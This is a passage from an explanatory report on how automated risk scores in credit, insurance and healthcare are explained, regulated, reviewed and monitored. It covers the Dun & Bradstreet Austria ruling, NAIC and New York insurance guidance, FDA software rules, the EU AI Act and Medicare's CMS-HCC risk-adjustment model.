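The European Union's highest court considered a less helpful explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

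The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company must give this explanation even if its model is complicated.

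An interpretable model therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, since an applicant may be unable to understand a regression formula with 500 weights. The ruling also doesn't ban black-box models. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much different personal data would have changed the result.

European and American law can therefore favour different explanations. For the applicant who scored 94, "had your debt been $3,000 lower" might be a sufficient explanation in Vienna. An American lender that cited only card debt would probably break the rule against leaving out a principal factor, because the applicant lost more points for credit history and late payments.

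The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a company can't always avoid it by adding a human to the process. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a score as the decision itself when another company "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a vendor's health score if an insurer's underwriters almost always follow it.

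### Readable factors that stand in for protected traits

Lenders may not use protected traits such as race or religion to refuse credit, but other factors can act as proxies for them. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can do this, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Both are easy to understand as reasons for a refusal.

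Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers from each of two ethnic groups. The default rate was 4% in group A and 8% in group B, and within each group it was the same whether or not people had moved home recently. But people in group B moved much more often.

| Borrowers | Group A | Group B | Default rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved recently | 8 defaults among 200 | 64 defaults among 800 | 7.2% |
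| Did not move | 32 defaults among 800 | 16 defaults among 200 | 4.8% |

A scorecard fitted to all 2,000 people would take points off for a recent move, because people who moved defaulted 1.5 times as often. But moving made no difference within each group, so the factor predicts default only because it indicates which group a person probably belongs to. An applicant would be given the reason "length of residence", which is specific and true of the model, but neither the applicant nor anyone reading the scorecard could tell that it was a proxy for group membership.

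To find this out, an analyst needs to know or estimate which group each borrower belongs to. An interpretable model makes the next step easier because the lender can remove the factor and see exactly whose scores change.

A harder case is a factor that predicts default within both groups but leads to more refusals in one. For decades, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB's revision removed the test, effective 21 July 2026, and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability. Husch Blackwell reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the agency had already stopped using the test in its supervision and now looks for direct evidence of intentional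 discrimination.

The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the CFPB's rule change contradicts 50 years of consistent law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. In the meantime, the CFPB is unlikely to look for proxies that lenders use unintentionally. Applicants can't easily find these proxies themselves, because a reason code describes only one person's refusal and finding a proxy requires comparing many people.

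New York expects insurers to look for such effects themselves. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) describes a July 2024 circular on outside consumer data and AI in underwriting and pricing. Under the circular, insurers should analyse both for unfair or unlawful discrimination and show that they are actuarially valid. An insurer needs both tests because a simple validity check would find nothing wrong with the factor for moving home, since a recent move does predict default among all 2,000 borrowers.

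### When the model is readable but secret

Trade secrecy can prevent an explanation even when the model is simple enough to explain. If Dun & Bradstreet really gave a few facts about CK equal weight, it could have explained her score in a paragraph. It argued that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that its refusal to explain further broke the law, but CK still had no adequate explanation when the case reached the EU court.

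The Vienna court's expert had recommended giving CK the formula, the data about her, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company had used the same rule for everyone. The EU court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to give all this to CK directly. A company that claims secrecy must instead show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see. Austria therefore can't apply a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

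This is a sensible compromise, because an explanation is of little use if nobody can check it. If a company told CK that a different address would have changed her result, she could not test this herself, but a judge or regulator could require the company to run the model again. The process is slow, however. The EU court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

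New York's circular is stricter with insurers that buy their models. Under it, an insurer should tell people what information led to an adverse decision and where that information came from, and cannot use a vendor's proprietary algorithm to excuse vague reasons. A life insurer that bought a score like MassMutual's would therefore need the vendor to supply the reasons along with the score. An earlier circular, from 2019, covered only life insurance underwriting, as Willkie explains in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024).

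Colorado's new law gives companies more protection. After an adverse decision in areas such as lending, insurance or healthcare, a company will have 30 days to describe the automated system's role and explain how to request more information. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. People can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to see the principal factors behind the score, and so may learn more than the applicant. The state has since adopted detailed rules, which set out when a company can refuse a review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

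Secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing a whole model than against giving reasons. The paper on the FICO entry suggests that FICO might not want to release an interpretable model even if it had one, because it could benefit from keeping a "secret sauce". A competitor could quickly copy a published scorecard. But the applicant who scored 94 could learn that late payments, credit history and card debt were the main reasons without seeing how many points each was worth.

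## What it takes to approve and run a risk score

A lender or insurer may be able to hide its scorecard from applicants, but regulators and the staff who run the score usually need to know more about it. To use a model every day after it has predicted well on old records, an insurer or hospital has to connect it to live data, get any approval it needs, decide who will act on its results, and keep checking that it still works. How hard this is depends partly on whether staff receive a single factor to apply to an existing table, an interpretable model such as a GAM, or a black box with SHAP values.

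### Connecting a model to live data

Developers usually train a model on already cleaned records. In daily use, the same data may arrive late, in a different format or not at all, so Lumiata's roll-out plan included a check that its figures matched the insurer's.

Suppose a hospital changes its laboratory software, and creatinine results start to arrive in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal result of 1.0 becomes 88.4. If staff see only that a patient's factor has jumped from 1.1 to 3, they may suspect an error but won't know where to look. With a GAM, they could see that creatinine accounted for the jump. SHAP would probably also rank creatinine first, so even an imperfect explanation can be good enough for finding the source of an error like this.

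Other data errors produce plausible scores with any model. If an insurer's system loses a month of pharmacy claims, members appear slightly healthier, and a group's factor might fall from 1.4 to 1.3, but no curve or list of reasons would look odd. The insurer can catch the error by comparing the number of claims that arrive with earlier months. Having fewer inputs reduces this work, but readability doesn't, so a boosted model with six inputs is easier to supply with data than a GAM with 60.

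### What insurance regulators ask about a model

American insurers often have to file the models they use to set prices. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) is a white paper, then in draft, with advice for the state officials who review these filings. It does not change any state's law. Reviewers have to decide whether rates are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. NAIC recommends that they check whether each input is related to expected claims or expenses, how the insurer handled missing and extreme values, and how premiums change for individual customers. A new model can leave the average price unchanged and still raise one customer's premium from $500 to $650, and the insurer should be able to explain why.

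The recommended review includes sub-models, whose outputs become inputs to another model, so it affects any score that an insurer buys as a factor. Multiplying the existing table by a vendor's score adds only one step to the rating formula, but it doesn't make the score much easier to approve, because the reviewer still needs to know how the vendor produced it.

NAIC acknowledges that even GLM results can be hard to explain to consumers. Insurers used to estimate each factor separately, so a regulator could check the factor for smoking by dividing smokers' average claims by everyone else's. This check doesn't work for a GLM, which adjusts each factor for the others. NAIC also acknowledges that many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own or little money to hire them.

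A readable factor can also look more certain than it is. The NAIC warns that a GLM in effect treats its data as fully credible, however little there is. Suppose a GLM gives a rare condition a factor of 1.5. If the estimate is based on 40 independent claims, the true factor could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 2.0. With 4,000 claims, the range would be about 1.45 to 1.55. The rating table shows 1.5 in both cases, so reviewers also need the margin of error.

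The white paper lists detailed questions for GLMs in one appendix and adapts them to tree models, GAMs and regularised GLMs in later ones. A regularised GLM penalises large weights, which pulls a factor towards 1 unless the data strongly support it, much as an actuary's credibility weighting does. Reviewers therefore need to know how the insurer chose the penalty. For a GAM, they can look at each curve and ask how the insurer chose its smoothness. A boosted model has no such curves or table of factors unless the modeller restricts how its inputs can interact. Otherwise, reviewers have to work from settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, and from importance rankings and plots of average predictions. These are useful, but the rankings can change when the insurer retrains the model.

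NAIC based its recommendations on car and home insurance, and they apply only partly to health insurance, although NAIC expects them to transfer readily to other lines. Questions about data and validation apply to any score. But federal law lets insurers vary individual and small-group health premiums only by age, area, tobacco use and whether the plan covers a family. An insurer couldn't use predicted illness to set those premiums, however well it explained the model. The recommendations are more relevant to large employers' plans, where insurers have more freedom to use a group's expected costs.

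### Does a rating factor have to make sense?

Reviewers often want to know why an input should affect claims as well as whether it does. Insurers' trade groups objected to this while the NAIC was drafting the white paper. They argued that prices have to reflect expected costs, and that an input can predict costs accurately even if nobody knows why. ASOP 12, the American professional standard on risk classification, supports them because it does not require actuaries to show that a characteristic causes the outcome. Requiring an intuitive reason could also make approval depend on who reviews the model, since one official might find it plausible that people who pay bills late make more claims, and another might not.

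But an insurer that tests enough inputs will find some that predict claims only by chance. If it tests 1,000 useless inputs at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to matter. Validating those 50 on new data would remove all but two or three, but it wouldn't remove a stable proxy, such as the lender's factor for moving home, which predicted default only because it indicated a borrower's ethnic group. A reviewer who asks for a reason may be more likely to investigate such a factor.

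A plausible explanation is weak evidence by itself, because people can think of one for almost any pattern. It seems sensible for regulators to ask for more data when the explanation is missing or strained, instead of rejecting the factor. NAIC's draft allows for this. Its main recommendations require a relationship with expected costs, and NAIC left guidance on causality and on searching data for chance patterns to possible later work.

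Insurers that file readable models may face more of these questions, because reviewers can object to a strange factor only if they can see it. A boosted model could contain the same pattern and attract less criticism. If regulators apply the same standard to both, they have to search the boosted model for such patterns, which takes more work than reading a table.

### The 2026 pilot and Connecticut's proposal

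In 2026, twelve states began testing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a broader set of questions about insurers' use of AI. Regulators can use it during an examination or send it as a separate questionnaire. It is not a certification, a rating system or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Most of the pilot states selected between one and ten insurers (NAIC minutes, 2026). *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that industry trade groups heavily criticised the project before it began.

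The fifth draft, which NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August, treats GLMs as a form of machine learning. According to the draft, they too can discriminate unfairly and need validation and monitoring. Insurers count their GLMs separately from generative AI and other machine-learning models, so a regulator who is less concerned about GLMs can limit the inquiry. This gives insurers that use only GLMs a modest advantage but doesn't exempt them.

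For high-risk models, the draft includes questions about how the insurer tested the model before using it, how it monitors for falling performance, when it last tested the model and whether it can modify a vendor's product. Another question covers how the insurer ensures "explainability and transparency", but the draft doesn't require a particular method. An interpretable model makes that question easier to answer but makes little difference to the others. Advice to a human can count as directly affecting consumers, so an insurer couldn't exclude something like Lumiata's traffic light just because an underwriter sets the final price. NAIC planned to revise the draft and consider it for adoption at its fall meeting.

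Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed going further, with ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims and a requirement that insurers have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026). Unlike the NAIC's model, the state's existing rules include an annual certification (Day Pitney, 2024). In September 2026 Connecticut also introduced separate rules for AI in state health plans, which serve more than 270,000 members, mostly public employees and their families (Udoma, 2026).

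Ongoing testing takes about as much work for a GLM as for a black box, because both require the insurer to compare predictions with results. The halt requirement seems aimed mainly at software that acts by itself, but an insurer whose pricing score produces a relative factor could meet it easily by setting every factor to 1 and going back to the table rate. An insurer whose model produces the whole price would need to keep another pricing method ready.

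### When software for doctors counts as a medical device

In the United States, a clinical risk score may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It uses medical information of the kind that clinicians normally review and discuss.
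- It supports a clinician's decision.
- The clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet the last one, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, the logic of its method, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. It also recommends that the software show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including which are missing. The FDA considers it unrealistic for clinicians to review this information in an emergency, when they have no time. The revised guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

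A doctor can easily review a points score such as CHADS₂ by checking each item and redoing the sum. A factor of 1.5 with no supporting information gives the doctor nothing to review. A black box with SHAP values falls between the two. The list of contributions may help the doctor notice a wrong input, but it doesn't let them check how the model combined the inputs. Developers therefore have a regulatory reason to prefer a model that doctors can follow.

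Readability can spare a developer the FDA's review in some cases, but not if the software fails another condition for exemption. A simple formula that analyses a heart tracing is still a device, and so is a readable alarm for a life-threatening emergency. The FDA can also authorise an opaque model after reviewing evidence about its performance, so hospitals can still buy black boxes. The agency cleared eCART, the boosted early warning score, in 2024.

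Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply. These include the intended use, the training data, the results of outside validation and the schedule for updates. The list does not include the model's weights, so a company could comply and still keep a formula secret, as Epic did with its sepsis model. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. If it does, hospitals will have to ask for the information in their contracts.

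### High-risk models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The same applies to AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor. Developers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and test its accuracy. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly and override it. The Act doesn't require an interpretable model, and a good explanation of the model's output wouldn't excuse a developer from testing or documenting the system.

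A table that actuaries write by hand probably falls outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules set by people. It is less clear whether a GLM counts as AI. A model that prices an employer's whole group might also fall outside the insurance category, which covers pricing for individuals.

The Act originally applied these duties to insurance from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the insurance date to 2 December 2027 and the medical device date to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, European insurers must still follow data protection law, including the duty to explain automated decisions.

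### Letting staff overrule the score

After approval, a score still has to fit into the work of the people who use it. A relative factor fits into the formulas that actuaries already use. An interpretable model may need a new screen, and a black box with explanations needs both software to calculate the explanations and training to keep users from misreading them.

But the ease of adding a factor can cause problems. At NAIC's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, described "fragile tool layering". A pilot works, more employees start using the tool, and the company realises only later that it never changed the process around the tool. Nobody has decided who is responsible when the tool is wrong. Imsirovic argued that a well-designed predictive model in such a company can create more risk than a more advanced system with proper controls.

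Interpretable models make it easier to correct one mistaken part of a score. Suppose a GLM multiplies a group's table rate by 1.3 for the members' ages and 1.2 for their industry, a total of 1.56. If an underwriter learns that the employer has replaced many older workers, the underwriter can lower the age factor to 1.1, which makes the total 1.32. With a black box, someone has to correct the list of employees and run the model again. This may take a minute if the insurer runs the model itself, but it may be impossible if a vendor sends one set of scores a month.

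An insurer can measure whether overrides help without understanding the model. Suppose underwriters reduce the factor from 1.2 to 1.0 for 100 groups because they think the score is too high. The overrides were right if those groups later cost 1.02 times the table rate, but wrong if they cost 1.18 times. To make this comparison, the insurer needs to save the original score and the reason for each change, and many systems would have to be set up to do this.

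Imsirovic suggested asking insurers for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. A reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to do any of these. An interpretable model can provide some of the information, but not more time for an underwriter to review each of 200 quotes or the authority to disagree.

### Noticing and repairing a score that has gone wrong

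Risk scores become less accurate as treatments, prices and patients change. The basic check is the actual-to-expected ratio, which works for any model but is hard to interpret when the expected number is small. If a life insurer expects 100 deaths in a year, 110 could easily be due to chance. If it expects 10,000, then 11,000 would almost certainly mean that the predictions were too low.

The overall ratio can also lead an insurer to make the wrong correction. Suppose treatment for one condition accounts for 10% of predicted costs, and a new drug raises the cost of that treatment by half. If the insurer responds by raising every prediction by 5%, the total will be right, but predictions will still be too low for members with the condition and will now be too high for everyone else.

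| Members | Share of predicted cost | Actual ÷ predicted | After raising every prediction by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 10% | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Everyone else | 90% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Total | 100% | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The total is now correct, but the insurer would charge most customers too much and still greatly underestimate costs for people with the condition. An analyst can find this problem by splitting the results by condition, even if no one understands how the model works.

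An interpretable model saves the most work when its predictions need correcting. If a GLM's predictions are too low for people with a particular condition, the actuary can multiply the factor for that condition by 1.5 and leave the others alone. With a black box, the insurer can retrain the model, but that may change predictions for people who don't have the condition. Multiplying the model's output by 1.5 for people who do is quick, but after several years the insurer may have a long list of corrections on top of a model that nobody can follow.

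Imsirovic considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence of control if it never leads to a change. He recommended that insurers decide in advance which changes to a model or its data should trigger another review. Vendor updates make this harder because they can change a score when the insurer has changed nothing. The insurer therefore needs a contract that requires notice of updates and lets it test the new version, even if the model is a simple regression. American developers of AI medical devices can ask the FDA to approve a plan for certain future changes so that they don't have to apply again for each one.

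### How Medicare calculates its risk score

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, has used an interpretable risk score on a very large scale since 2004. It pays private Medicare Advantage plans a monthly amount for each member, adjusted for that person's expected medical costs. The model, CMS-HCC, groups diagnoses into categories and gives each category a weight. If a member has related diagnoses that differ in severity, only the most serious category counts.

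The weights for age, sex and illness are added together. A woman's score might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 0.17 |
| Heart failure | 0.36 |
| Extra for having both | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.10 |

Medicare then makes two adjustments and multiplies the result by the plan's base payment:

payment = base × (total ÷ normalisation factor) × (1 − coding adjustment)

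The normalisation factor corrects for growth in average scores. If the average score in traditional Medicare has risen from 1.00 to 1.05 since Medicare estimated the weights, dividing by 1.05 brings it back to 1. Otherwise, payments would rise by 5% just because doctors recorded more diagnoses. The coding adjustment lowers scores because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for similar patients. It has been 5.9%, the legal minimum, for several years. With a base of $1,000 a month and a patient whose score is 1.10, the plan gets $1,000 × (1.10 ÷ 1.05) × 0.941, or about $986 a month.

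The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) reviews the system every year. It published its proposals for 2027, including a table of weights, in the *Advance Notice of Methodological Changes for Calendar Year (CY) 2027* on 26 January 2026. It took comments until 25 February and had to publish its decisions by 6 April. Plans need the weights early because their bids for the following year are due at the start of June.

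### What published weights reward

Anyone can use the weights to calculate what a diagnosis is worth. Without heart failure, the woman's total would be 0.62 and the plan would get about $556. Recording the diagnosis brings in another $430 a month, or more than $5,000 a year. An insurer can compare this with the cost of sending a nurse to her home or paying staff to search her old records. Some of the diagnoses they find are real illnesses that her doctor forgot to record, but others are doubtful or lead to no treatment. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each service, so they have less reason to record every condition.

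MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that heavier coding would raise payments to private plans by about $40 billion in 2025, even after the 5.9% cut.

A uniform cut is crude because it also lowers scores that weren't inflated. Suppose two plans have equally healthy members whose scores should average 1.00, but one plan's heavier coding raises its average to 1.10. After the cut, the heavy coder's average is 1.035 and the other plan's is 0.941, so the second plan is underpaid. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) points out that the cut also applies to new members, whose scores may depend almost entirely on age and sex. Plans can't inflate those scores by adding diagnoses. The Academy asked CMS to publish how its adjustments affect different kinds of members and plans.

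The published weights also make the system easier to fix. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a version of the model that removed some categories especially open to heavy coding and gave several related categories equal weights. For example, CMS no longer pays more for diabetes with complications than for diabetes without them, so a plan gains nothing by recording the complication under diabetes. CMS could make these changes because each category had its own weight, and insurers could calculate how much they would lose.

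For 2027, CMS proposed to re-estimate the weights with newer data and to stop counting diagnoses from medical record reviews that a plan had not linked to a visit. In its final announcement in April 2026, it kept the existing weights but went ahead with excluding those diagnoses. The exclusion addresses where diagnoses come from and would be just as useful with an opaque model.

### Would a black box be harder to game?

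In a consultation that began in November 2025, CMS asked whether to test alternatives to the model, including AI or machine learning and "inferred" models that would rely less on the diagnoses plans submit. The American Academy of Actuaries said it was open to testing them. It recommended that CMS require enough documentation for independent review and ongoing monitoring, including checks for bias. It also warned that if a model used the amount of care people receive as an input, plans could gain from providing unnecessary care.

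Complexity alone would probably not stop plans from gaming the score. A plan with a copy of a boosted model could add each possible diagnosis to a member's record, rerun the model and list the additions that raised the payment most. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but plans need the model to prepare their bids, and large insurers could estimate much of it from the payments they receive. Patients and independent researchers would have more trouble working out what Medicare was rewarding. Using information that plans can't easily change would do more to prevent gaming, and CMS could build such a model as a readable regression.
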